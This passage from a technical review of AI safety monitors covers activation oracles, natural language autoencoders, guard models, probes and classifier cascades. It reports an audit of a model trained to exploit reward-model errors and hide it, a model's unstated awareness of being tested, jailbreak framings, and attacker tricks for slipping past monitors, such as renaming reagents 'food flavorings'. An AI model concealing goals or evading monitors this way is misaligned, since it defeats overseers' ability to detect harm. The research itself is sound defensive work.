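For the new training set, Claude Sonnet 4.6 split the target model's written reasoning in two and wrote a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from the model's activations on that part. Changing only the questions raised the oracle's score on a new benchmark from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance. The researchers also trained on text that the target model had written, used five neighbouring layers instead of one and doubled the strength of the inserted activations. All four changes together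 brought the score to 0.435.

At first, the new questions led the oracle to invent more details, probably because they taught it to make specific claims, which are easier to prove false. The other changes then raised its score for avoiding such errors from 68.8% to 84.6%. The paper reports a marginal overall gain in capability and a substantial one in ease of use.

Some of the poor results for oracles may come from a badly placed threshold. Oracles based on Qwen tend to answer "No" whatever the question. On one sycophancy task, the original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50 but an AUROC of 0.83. A badly placed threshold can't explain Jakkli and colleagues' figure of 0.60, because it is an AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. They also used a different sycophancy task.

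Developers can also ask the same question several times. On the secret-word task, a single answer was right 46.6% of the time. When the researchers took ten answers and accepted a word only if at least eight agreed, 94.3% of the accepted words were right, but they accepted a word in only 19.4% of cases. This rule yielded the right word in about 18% of all cases, so it is better suited to an auditor who needs a reliable lead than to monitoring, which requires high recall.

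The paper also reports that further training on specific tasks never made an oracle better than a simple linear probe. A developer who already knows the question and has labels for it would gain little from an oracle.

### Oracles that stop reporting a word

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that training an oracle on a suspicious model's own activations can make the oracle miss exactly what an auditor is looking for, even though the auditor might expect that oracle to read the model best.

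They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words (leaf, moon, wave, flag or book) and trained an oracle on each copy's activations. Every oracle had the same training questions and answers, and only the source of the activations differed. The effect was clearest for copies that gave helpful hints about the word and had trained on nothing but the game:

| Source of the oracle's training activations | Exact word recovered | Word or close associate recovered |
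|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 94% | 99% |
| A copy hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| A copy hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

The training loss is a plausible cause. A copy that hides "leaf" carries some trace of the word in most of its activations, even on unrelated topics, but the training answers are unrelated to the word. If the trace makes the oracle put 20% of its probability on "leaf" when the correct answer is "yes", at most 80% is left for "yes", so the loss is at least $-\ln 0.8$, or 0.22. The oracle can avoid this loss by learning not to say "leaf", and almost nothing in the training data would reward saying it.

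Evidence from inside the oracle fits this explanation. A linear probe on a late layer could still identify the hidden word far more often than chance, although the oracle ranked that word low as an output. Bersia and Gaintseva then undid the fine-tuning a few layers at a time, and undoing it in layers 18 to 23 restored the most probability to the hidden word. In Li and Shen's terms, the oracle's decision rule doesn't use information that the oracle has.

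Each word came from a few particular fine-tuned copies, so a probe might detect the copy rather than the word. Bersia and Gaintseva give this warning about their probes on the copies' activations, and it seems to apply to probes inside the oracle too. The first row of the table is therefore better evidence than the probe result that the activations contained the word.

They also trained a model to hide both "leaf" and "moon". The oracle trained on "leaf" gave "moon" a much higher probability than "leaf", and the oracle trained on "moon" did the reverse, so the blind spot is in the oracle, not the model under audit. But training on a model that hid some other word also lowered recovery, from 94% to 71%, so part of the damage was more general.

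These results cover one base model, five words and an artificial game. On copies of the model trained to refuse all requests for the word, every oracle did worse and the differences between them were smaller. Still, if auditors have an earlier version of the model without the suspected behaviour, using an oracle trained on that version is an easy precaution.

### Predictive Concept Decoders

Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, force the reader to work from a short list. For each token, an encoder takes Llama-3.1-8B's activation $a$ and keeps the 16 strongest of 32,768 concepts:

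$$a' = W_{\text{emb}}\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,a+b)$$

$W_{\text{enc}}$ and $b$ give each concept a score, and $W_{\text{emb}}$ turns the 16 highest scores back into a vector, $a'$. The decoder, a copy of Llama with a small trainable adapter, receives $a'$ instead of the original activation. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so its concepts have to be useful for many questions. People can also read the concepts' labels to check what an answer was based on.

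Training uses passages of web text, each cut into three stretches of 16 tokens. Llama reads the first two, the encoder $\mathcal{E}$ processes the activations from the second, and the decoder predicts the third:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{t=1}^{16}\log p\left(s_t\mid s_{<t},\,\mathcal{E}(a_{1:16})\right)$$

Here $s_t$ is token $t$ of the third stretch. Prediction errors update both the encoder and the decoder, so the two are trained end to end to predict text. Huang and colleagues then freeze the encoder and train the decoder to answer questions about what Llama assumes about a user, such as their job or marital status.

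They tested the decoder on gender and age, which they had left out of the question training. After at least 36 million tokens of text prediction, it did about as well as a LatentQA decoder that received the full activations. When they used a frozen SAE as the encoder and trained only the decoder, accuracy was poor. This is fairly direct evidence that a code learned for reconstruction can be a bad input for a decoder. But the SAE had trained on at most 144 million tokens, about a thousandth of what Tillman and Mossing used, so a better SAE might have led to higher accuracy.

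### Where ordinary SAEs did better

The concepts improved with more training data, but only up to a point. To find out why, Huang and colleagues trained several encoders on the same text. They measured how well a language model could predict each concept's activity from its label, and how well the best single concept identified traits of the user.

| Encoder | What the loss rewards | Effect of more training data |
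|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE | Rebuilding the current activations (squared error, or L2) | Kept improving with 50 active latents |
| KL SAE, current tokens | Preserving Llama's predictions at the same tokens | Levelled off, and identified user traits less well |
| KL SAE, future tokens | Preserving Llama's predictions at later tokens | Levelled off, and identified user traits less well |
| Predictive Concept Decoder | Predicting the later text | Levelled off |

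The Predictive Concept Decoder had better concepts than the ordinary SAE with 50 active latents when both had fewer than 36 million tokens. With more tokens, the decoder levelled off and the SAE overtook it. Both KL versions, which use the loss of end-to-end SAEs, also levelled off, so the cause seems to be training on predictions, whether of current or future tokens. Huang and colleagues suggest that this loss may be too easy to minimise, in which case it would put little pressure on the encoder to learn further distinctions.

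The ordinary SAE also did better in a test where Huang and colleagues added a known concept, such as oceans or denim, to Llama's activations. They looked up the 16 entries in each dictionary that best matched the added vector. Both dictionaries reliably contained at least one related entry, but the SAE had more that were directly relevant. The SAE was therefore the better dictionary for a person to read, although it was the worse input for a trained decoder. They conclude that standard SAEs may still be the best dictionaries for studying a model's activations.

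### Awareness of jailbreaks

Huang and colleagues collected attacks that got Llama to give dangerous instructions, applying three templates to 50 harmful actions. They then gave the decoder Llama's activations from the prompt and asked it questions such as "What is the assistant thinking about right now?" They counted an answer as aware if it identified the harmful action.

On a template that presents the request as part of a dream, the awareness rate was 50% for the Predictive Concept Decoder and below 30% for every other method, including asking Llama itself about the conversation. On the most complicated template, called 3 Words, removing the 16-concept bottleneck more than tripled awareness, even though the decoder had never trained on full activations and the change should have made the task harder. The activations must have contained information about the harmful action that the 16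 concepts omitted.

End-to-end training for text prediction can therefore lose safety information, just as training for reconstruction can. More training reduced the problem. Awareness on 3 Words became noticeable only at around 72 million tokens. Passing on 32 concepts instead of 16 also helped, but passing on 64 sometimes did worse, probably because the decoder's input then differed too much from its training inputs.

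Training with the bottleneck seems to have made the decoder better at reading activations, even when the bottleneck was removed at test time. Without the bottleneck, a Predictive Concept Decoder has the same architecture as a LatentQA decoder, and both were trained on the same data, but the Predictive Concept Decoder did substantially better. Having to work from a few concepts during training may have made it more sensitive to details.

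These percentages are not enough to judge the decoder as a monitor. All the prompts were successful jailbreaks, so the test measured recall but not the false-alarm rate. Huang and colleagues also tried three wordings of the question and, for each method and template, kept the one that gave the most awareness.

### Natural Language Autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train their two models to minimise

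$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim \mathrm{AV}(h)}\left[\lVert h-\mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

where $z$ is the activation verbalizer's (AV) description of the activation $h$, and $\mathrm{AR}(z)$ is the activation reconstructor's attempt to rebuild $h$ from it. The activations all have length 1. Ordinary training can't pass the error back through a choice of words, so the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning: it writes several descriptions, and those with a lower reconstruction error earn a higher reward. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression on the same descriptions.

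Both models first go through a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and describes what a language model might be processing at the end of each one. The verbalizer learns to produce these descriptions from activations, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. Explained variance is about 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and reaches 0.6 to 0.8 after reinforcement learning.

The descriptions helped Fraser-Taliente and colleagues investigate why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case where it answered in Russian, the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began and before any obvious clue in the message. The researchers suspected that some training examples had translated prompts but untranslated replies, and they later found such examples.

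Anthropic also used the method to look for signs that Claude believed it was being tested. They took descriptions at 50 random tokens of each response and counted the response as aware if any description referred to an evaluation. Anthropic reports that, by this measure, Claude was aware of being tested in 16% of cases in a test of destructive coding, although it never said so. The rate was 26% on a well-known set of programming problems and below 1% in ordinary conversations.

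Nobody can check these rates against the model's true beliefs, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether they changed in the expected direction. Making test prompts more realistic generally lowered the rate or left it unchanged. Pushing the model's activations towards "this is a test" raised the rate, and pushing them away lowered it. The rates are still not probabilities that the model believes it is being tested. In a blackmail test, the measure missed some cases where Claude had openly said it suspected a test, because the 50 sampled tokens came from other parts of the text.

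The most demanding test was an audit of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. Its training data had included documents about an invented research paper describing supposed errors in the reward models that score an AI's answers during training. Further training taught the model to exploit those errors, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes, and to conceal that it was doing so. An AI auditor had to discover the motive behind the odd behaviour. Without access to the training data, it succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with a Natural Language Autoencoder and less than 3% with other interpretability tools.

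Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. One trained on generic text had latents for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the motive behind them. The autoencoder that succeeded was also trained on generic text for reconstruction, so the training objective alone can't explain its success.

The advantage disappeared when the auditor could search the documents that contained the invented paper, because searching alone then worked well. The choice of layer also mattered, since the output of autoencoders trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned individual habits but not reward models.

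### What the warm start and the penalty contribute

The reconstruction loss does not require readable text. In early experiments without the warm start, some runs degenerated into garbled text while explained variance kept rising. With the warm start, the verbalizer begins by writing readable prose, and a KL penalty discourages it from moving far from that starting point. Both are forms of supervision, although nobody labels activations by hand.

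On some tests, verbalizers reached most of their final performance by the end of the warm start. The Opus 4.6 verbalizer's descriptions supported 83% accuracy on a set of classification tasks after the warm start and 86% at the end of training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also fine-tuned verbalizers from several stages of training into question-answering oracles. The one taken right after the warm start sometimes beat those that had also undergone reinforcement learning. Training a model to reproduce the preceding text often prepared it about as well for this fine-tuning and took less compute.

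Training for reconstruction adds some detail to the descriptions. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) retrained autoencoders on three open models and tested whether descriptions captured details beyond the topic. For example, "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" have the same topic but different lenders. Another language model answered a question about one sentence, using either that sentence's description or the other's. After the warm start, the correct answer was typically two to three times as probable with the right description as with the wrong one. Within a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning, the factor was between about 3 and 11, depending on the model.

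In the audit, the verbalizer's starting weights may have mattered more than the warm-start text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues initialized the verbalizer as a copy of the model under audit, so unlike an SAE, it had already learned from the documents about the invented paper. Mentions of reward models generally increased during training, which they interpret as training drawing out knowledge the copy already had. But that prior knowledge also makes it harder to tell which parts of the verbalizer's output came from the activation and which came from its own weights.

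The warm start also affects whether the descriptions are true. Lek and colleagues cite later research on robustness in which autoencoders with different starting points reached similar reconstruction accuracy, but their claims differed in plausibility. If so, the reconstruction loss can't explain why one set of descriptions is more believable than another. In the same research, the claims of normally initialised autoencoders became less plausible during training.

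Much of the useful safety information therefore seems to come from combining the language model's vocabulary and background knowledge with the warm start and the penalty, which keep the output readable, and the reconstruction loss, which rewards details specific to the activation. The experiments don't measure the penalty's contribution separately.

### False details

Natural Language Autoencoders often invent details. In one of Lek and colleagues' examples, the text gives a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description gives his name as Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. These names are wrong, but the description still conveys that the text has just given someone's real name, and it comes close to the sound of the surname. That may be enough to rebuild much of the activation.

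Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstructing an activation from its description tests only whether the description identifies the activation. If the verbalizer always wrote "king" for text about a queen and "queen" for text about a king, the reconstructor could learn the swap and rebuild every activation perfectly from false descriptions. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, describes a real case in which reconstruction depended on the wording of a false claim.

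Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing descriptions or translating them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so the exact wording carries little hidden information. But this test would not detect the swapped king and queen, because a French translation would preserve the swap.

They also found that deleting true claims usually hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, so training the verbalizer for better reconstruction should somewhat favor accuracy. Yet the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. In Lek and colleagues' three models, false claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved. The two teams used different models and judges, so the trend may depend on either.

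Lek and colleagues propose a change to the objective. When the reconstructor must output a single vector of length 1, the lowest possible average loss for a description $z$ is

$$2-2\,\lVert\mu(z)\rVert$$

where $\mu(z)$ is the average of all activations that would lead to that description. Suppose an activation points up, down, left or right with equal probability. With no description, the average is zero and the loss is 2. A description that says "left or right" rules out half the possibilities, but left and right also average to zero, so the loss is still 2. The verbalizer earns nothing for a true and informative statement.

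An alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description and trains it to remove the noise. If the noisy copy could have come from either "up" or "left", the words "left or right" rule out "up", so the description now earns a reward. The table shows the share of claims that the source text contradicted or did not support.

| Target model | Anthropic's released autoencoder | Retrained with the original loss | Flow-NLA |
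|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus 8B | – | 81.3% | 72.8% |

The descriptions remained about equally useful on average. The test closest to safety monitoring was to predict whether the model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification. Flow-NLA did slightly better than the retrained version on this test for Gemma and slightly worse for the other two models.

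Most claims still lacked support in the text, but some of them may still be true of the model. "This is a safety test" would count as unsupported if it wasn't stated in the text, yet it is the kind of belief an auditor hopes to find. Invented names and quotations, however, are errors. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than specific details, and that claims which recurred at several tokens were more likely to be true. They use the descriptions to form hypotheses, which they then check by other means. The computation required also limits the method to audits for now, since they consider it impractical to read every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

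## Monitors trained directly on safety labels

A developer with enough labelled examples can train a model directly on the safety question instead of training it to describe activations. This training updates the representation as well as the final classifier. Guard models work this way, learning from text labelled safe or unsafe. Classifiers that need less compute reuse most of the monitored model and retrain only its last layers. Direct training usually improves detection of familiar harms, but the gain over a classifier trained on frozen activations can be small, and it sometimes disappears on unfamiliar data.

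### Where the gradients flow

Training lowers the loss by moving each weight in the opposite direction to its gradient. Suppose a model has $L$ layers and a classifier turns the last activation $h_L$ into a score $s$. The gradient for the weights $\theta_\ell$ of layer $\ell$ is a product with one term for each step between that layer and the loss:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \theta_\ell}=\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial s}\cdot\frac{\partial s}{\partial h_L}\cdot\frac{\partial h_L}{\partial h_{L-1}}\cdots\frac{\partial h_\ell}{\partial \theta_\ell}$$

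Training computes this product backwards from the loss and can stop at any layer.

| Monitor | Weights that the safety loss changes | Where the gradient stops |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on frozen activations | The probe's | At the activations |
| Partly retrained classifier | The last few layers' | At the last frozen layer |
| Fully fine-tuned guard model | Every layer's | At the text |

In the two-coordinate example, let the code be $z = at + ch$ and the probe's score be $wz$. Training for reconstruction gives $a = 1$ and $c = 0$. Suppose $w$ starts at 0.1. If the encoder is frozen, training changes only $w$, moving it towards 0 because the code contains no information about harm. If the gradient continues into the encoder and topics follow a bell curve, the gradient is about +0.21 for $a$ and −0.05 for $c$, so training lowers the weight on topic and raises the weight on harm.

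A partly retrained classifier can learn new ways to process the information its frozen layers pass on, but it can't recover what those layers discarded. Developers normally retrain a copy of the last layers, so the assistant's own replies don't change.

### Guard models

Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) report in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* that the widely used open guard models have 2 to 27 billion parameters and were trained on about 10,000 to 87,000 examples. They trained their own guards, with 400 million parameters, on 29,095 labelled prompts from the Aegis 2.0 dataset.

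Changing more of the network's weights through full fine-tuning did not help compared with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to each weight matrix. In one of the two models, LoRA adjusted about 8 million weights instead of 396 million. With well-chosen learning rates for both methods, LoRA had a balanced accuracy of 84.4% and full fine-tuning had 84.1%.

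The training target mattered more. Some guards learned to write only a verdict, and others learned to add a one-sentence reason after it. The loss for the second kind rewards the guard for predicting each word of the verdict and reason, much as LatentQA's loss does for answers. Because the guard writes its verdict first, the reason can improve the verdict only by changing what the guard learns in training. The table compares two LoRA-trained guards with an 8-billion-parameter model that was instructed to classify the prompts but had no guard training.

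| Model | Balanced accuracy, familiar prompts | Balanced accuracy, WildJailbreak | Harmless but alarming prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard trained on verdicts | 78.7% | 55.7% | 66.0% |
| Guard trained on verdicts and reasons | 82.7% | 69.0% | 29.1% |
| Prompted 8B model | 76.8% | 77.7% | 2.6% |

On familiar prompts, reasons produced a gain that a meaningless sentence of the same length didn't, so the reasons' content seems to have mattered. A yes-or-no label gives the network little information about why a request is harmful. However, the prompted 8B model wrote the reasons, so the guard may have benefited from that model's knowledge.

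Both guards beat the 8B model on familiar prompts, but they did worse on synthetic jailbreaks and flagged harmless prompts far more often. The models differ greatly in size, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training on labels. It does show that accuracy on familiar data is a poor basis for choosing between a trained guard and a general model.

### Reusing most of the monitored model

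Running a separate guard on every request takes a lot of compute. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested less compute-intensive classifiers at Anthropic. They trained every classifier on the same roughly 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which were requests for information about biological weapons. Many of the prompts used jailbreak templates, ciphers or other languages.

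The test set included about 4,000 disguised dangerous questions, some with disguises absent from training, and 2,500 successful attacks by human testers. The researchers summarised detection across false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10%, giving the range from 0.1% to 1% the same weight as the range from 1% to 10%. The compute figures below are shares of the compute used by the monitored model. The figures for the reused models are illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the real figures confidential.

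| Classifier | Extra compute | Detection compared with separate fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the average activation | 0.1% | Worse than a model costing 0.6% |
| Probe on each token, highest moving average | 0.1% | Between models costing 2% and 9% |
| Probe after an added question about harm | 3% | Between models costing 2% and 9% |
| Last layer retrained, with the added question | 4.25% | About equal to a model costing 25% |

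The last two rows come closest to isolating the effect of retraining, because both classifiers process the same added question. Retraining a single layer on the safety loss improved detection considerably. Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers did not clearly improve it further, and these classifiers remained slightly behind the fully retrained model.

The partly retrained classifiers had a much higher loss on familiar data than fully trained models with similar test results. A developer who chose classifiers by that loss would have rejected some of the best detectors. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues think the larger underlying model helped these classifiers generalise. They did not test the new classifiers against attackers who could target them directly. The small separate models might also have done better with more training.

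### What end-to-end training adds

Many published comparisons of frozen and tuned detectors use different training labels for each. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026), for instance, compares a small classifier on Llama's activations with released guard models, using scores for the guards from earlier work. The classifier's F1 score on the BeaverTails dataset is 82.7%, compared with 71.8% for one guard and 86.7% for another, but differences in training data could explain either gap.

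*Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment* (Krishna, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports a matched comparison of a linear probe, a full-sized guard trained with LoRA, and a "side network" on four language models. The side network is a small model that runs alongside the frozen language model and reads its activations at every layer. The safety loss changes only the side network. The table shows the range of AUROCs across the four language models.

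| Task | Linear probe | Side network | Full-sized guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.96–0.98 | 0.98–0.99 | 0.96–0.99 |
| Unsafe requests | 0.88–0.92 | 0.93–0.94 | 0.90–0.94 |
| Unsafe replies | 0.85–0.91 | 0.92–0.93 | 0.91–0.94 |
| Unsupported claims in summaries | 0.62–0.83 | 0.88–0.90 | 0.88–0.93 |

End-to-end training greatly improved detection of unsupported claims but only slightly improved detection of hate speech. The side network kept most of the gain on unsupported claims while adding less than 1% to the model's compute, whereas the full-sized guard doubled the compute. The frozen activations therefore contained much of the information that the probe missed. Reusing the larger model's activations also helped, since small guards given only the text scored 0.59 to 0.62 on unsupported claims.

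Frozen features also seem to work better for broad questions than for narrow ones. In *HarmThoughts* (2026), a benchmark of harmful behaviour in models' written reasoning, linear probes scored 35 to 40 points lower when they had to choose among 16 detailed labels instead of just harmful or not. Some drop is expected with so many options, but fine-tuning substantially improved detection of the detailed behaviours.

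Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations as a model writes them. They compared a linear probe on frozen activations with one trained together with LoRA weights in the layers before it. The table gives recall at a 10% false-positive rate on two Llama models.

| Test | 8B, frozen | 8B, LoRA | 70B, frozen | 70B, LoRA |
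|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Medical answers (not in training) | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Trivia | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Mathematics (not in training) | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.65 |

LoRA helped in seven of eight cases, including on medical answers. The exception was mathematics with the larger model, where the frozen probe detected slightly more errors. LoRA still had the higher AUROC there (0.875 against 0.864), so that exception is weak evidence for frozen features.

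These LoRA weights are inside the model that writes the answers, so training them can change what it writes. Obeso and colleagues added a KL penalty for changing the model's predictions. At one setting, the smaller model's predictions stayed almost the same and the AUROC on long answers was 0.890, compared with about 0.85 for the frozen probe.

### Harms missing from the training set

Fine-tuning can damage useful features that the training data doesn't cover. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) proves this for a simple network, and a small example shows why. Suppose a monitor's score is

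$$s = v\,(b_1x_1+b_2x_2)$$

where $x_1$ and $x_2$ measure signs of harm in English and in Swahili, and the correct score is $2x_1+2x_2$. Pretraining has set $b_1=b_2=1$, $v$ starts at 1, and every training request is in English. A probe changes only $v$, which settles at 2 and gives the correct score in both languages. Fine-tuning changes $v$ and $b_1$ together, in small steps, until both are about 1.41. The English score is now correct, but $b_2$ is still 1, so the Swahili score is about 30% too low. The probe's advantage depends on good pretrained features. If $b_2$ were 0, neither method could detect harm in Swahili.

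Feng and colleagues' guard model lost most of its recall on new kinds of failure. They did not train a probe on frozen representations with the same labels, so their results don't show that fine-tuning alone caused the drop.

McKenzie and colleagues tested both probes on frozen features and fine-tuned models on unfamiliar data. Their probes on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model had a higher average AUROC than a fully fine-tuned 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, but a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama model generally did better than the probes. Because the probes used a larger underlying model, their advantage over Gemma doesn't show that frozen features are better in themselves. At a 1% false-positive rate, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations, compared with 55% for the best language-model monitor. Adding just 32 examples from the new setting markedly improved the probes.

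Some fine-tuned detectors do generalise. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) describes one that worked well on four risk topics absent from its training data, though this was probably easier because the test and training prompts came from the same collection. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) withheld whole types of jailbreak from a fine-tuned classifier's training data. The results suggested that performance would drop for some types, depending on how closely they resembled the types used in training.

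Public test sets may also overstate the accuracy of guard models. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), one guard's accuracy fell from 64.8% on public benchmark prompts to 24.1% on 145 newly written ones, while another's fell by only 6.5 points. The guards may have seen some public prompts in training, or the new prompts may have been harder.

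### Maintaining a trained monitor

A monitor trained on safety labels usually needs new labels and more training to handle a new safety question. *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale* (2026) found that existing guards transferred poorly to harms by AI agents, and that fine-tuning one on examples of those harms greatly improved its performance. On a separate agent-safety benchmark, the retrained guard was the most accurate model tested, but its accuracy was only 61.7%.

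Monitoring for ten safety questions could require ten fine-tuned guards, and each would have fewer parts to inspect than a probe on sparse codes. Fine-tuning also changes the model's layers, so an SAE trained on the original model may not fit them.

Classifiers that reuse the monitored model avoid some of this expense but depend on that model's version. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) examines this problem for probes that developers leave unchanged when they update the model. A threshold that gave few false alarms before the update may give more afterward. Training the monitored model against its own monitor may also change the signal the monitor uses.

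### Labels are also a proxy

End-to-end training fits the representation to the labels, which can differ from what the developer wants to detect. In Anthropic's bioweapons data, the written rules also prohibited teaching the model a new cipher, because attackers use ciphers to hide requests. A classifier that flags a harmless cryptography lesson may therefore be following its labels correctly.

Judging whether an answer is dangerous requires a similar choice. The grader in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) counts how many topics from a prepared list an answer covers, and also checks for technical depth and concrete steps. Counting topics can overrate an answer that covers most of the list but gets the one essential step wrong, and underrate an answer that covers little of the list but includes exactly what an attacker lacked.

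Labels can also contradict one another. Alderete and colleagues found 219 test entries in Aegis 2.0 whose prompts also appeared in the training data, 34 of them with a different label. Obeso and colleagues tested their automatic labeller on passages with deliberately inserted errors. It found 80.6% of the errors but also flagged 15.8% of the unchanged names and other details.

A larger model can't fix a badly defined category. In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026), the same three harm categories had F1 scores of only 0.29 to 0.42 for every model, from small text classifiers to an 8-billion-parameter guard model. The paper attributes the low scores to how the categories were defined rather than to the models' capacity.

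Even a correct label may apply to the wrong part of a text. Suppose two conversations open with the same harmless paragraph, and one later turns to making a weapon. A monitor that scores every token receives the label "harmful" for one copy of the paragraph and "harmless" for the other, so ordinary training pushes its score there towards 50%. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reduce this problem by weighting the loss at token $t$ by

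$$w_t=\frac{\exp(\bar z_t/\tau)}{\sum_u\exp(\bar z_u/\tau)}$$

where $\bar z_t$ is the probe's average raw score over the latest 16 tokens and $\tau$ sets how strongly the loss concentrates on high scores. The harmless opening gets little weight if the probe already scores it low. A confident false alarm in a harmless conversation gets a lot.

### Cascades

A cascade runs a cheap detector on everything and a more expensive one on selected cases. If the first costs $C_1$ per request and sends a share $f$ of harmless traffic to a second that costs $C_2$, the average cost is approximately

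$$C = C_1 + f\,C_2$$

because harmful requests are rare. A probe that adds 0.1% to the monitored model's compute and sends 5% of requests to a classifier as expensive as that model costs 5.1% in total.

The first stage of a two-stage monitor can tolerate a mismatched objective because its false alarms lead only to another check. OpenAI, for example, uses a fast classifier to detect conversations about biology, then applies a monitor that uses more compute. Topic is a reasonable way to choose which conversations to check further, though it would be a bad reason on its own to block a biology student.

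An attack that the first stage dismisses never reaches the second, so if the first stage forwards 98% of attacks and the second catches 95% of those, the cascade catches about 93%. An attacker can also try to hide the topic. Anthropic's testers got a model to call chemical reagents "food flavorings", which could make a dangerous answer look like a recipe.

In Cunningham, Peng and colleagues' tests, using a probe or a single retrained layer as the first stage cut the compute needed for the full classifier by more than a factor of ten without significantly reducing detection. Some cascades did slightly better than the full classifier alone, probably because the first stage removed cases the second would have flagged by mistake. McKenzie and colleagues sent the cases closest to the probe's median score to a second model and averaged the two scores. This helped even when the second model alone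 was worse than the probe, which suggests the two made different mistakes.

Anthropic developed this approach further in its successor to Constitutional Classifiers, which it uses to guard against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic, the original system increased compute use by 23.7% and refusals of harmless requests by 0.38%. The successor increases compute use by about 1%.

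In the new system, a linear probe on Claude's frozen activations reads the whole exchange as Claude writes. During a month-long trial on real requests, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5. The final raw score weights the probe at 55% and the fine-tuned classifier at 45%. The table compares this system with three earlier designs. A serious breach is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, each meeting at least half as many grading criteria as an unprotected model's answer.

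| System | Compute, relative to the first row | Serious breaches per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and replies | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small fine-tuned classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and fine-tuned classifier | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

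In a separate test on about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers, each detector was set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. The probe stopped more attacks than the smaller fine-tuned classifier and almost as many as the Haiku classifier, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier worked better than combining the two fine-tuned classifiers, because the classifiers' errors overlapped more with each other than with the probe's. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues chose the weights for each combination using the test data, which may slightly exaggerate the gains.

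The savings in compute are much better established than the improvement in security. Testers made about 198,000 attempts against the final system over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one serious breach. At the previous cascade's rate, the same number of attempts would have produced about 1.7 serious breaches, so the difference could easily be chance. No tester found a method that extracted detailed answers to all eight questions. Participants in the bounty programme had found no such method against the previous cascade either, but experts outside the programme later did, with considerable effort and automated tools.
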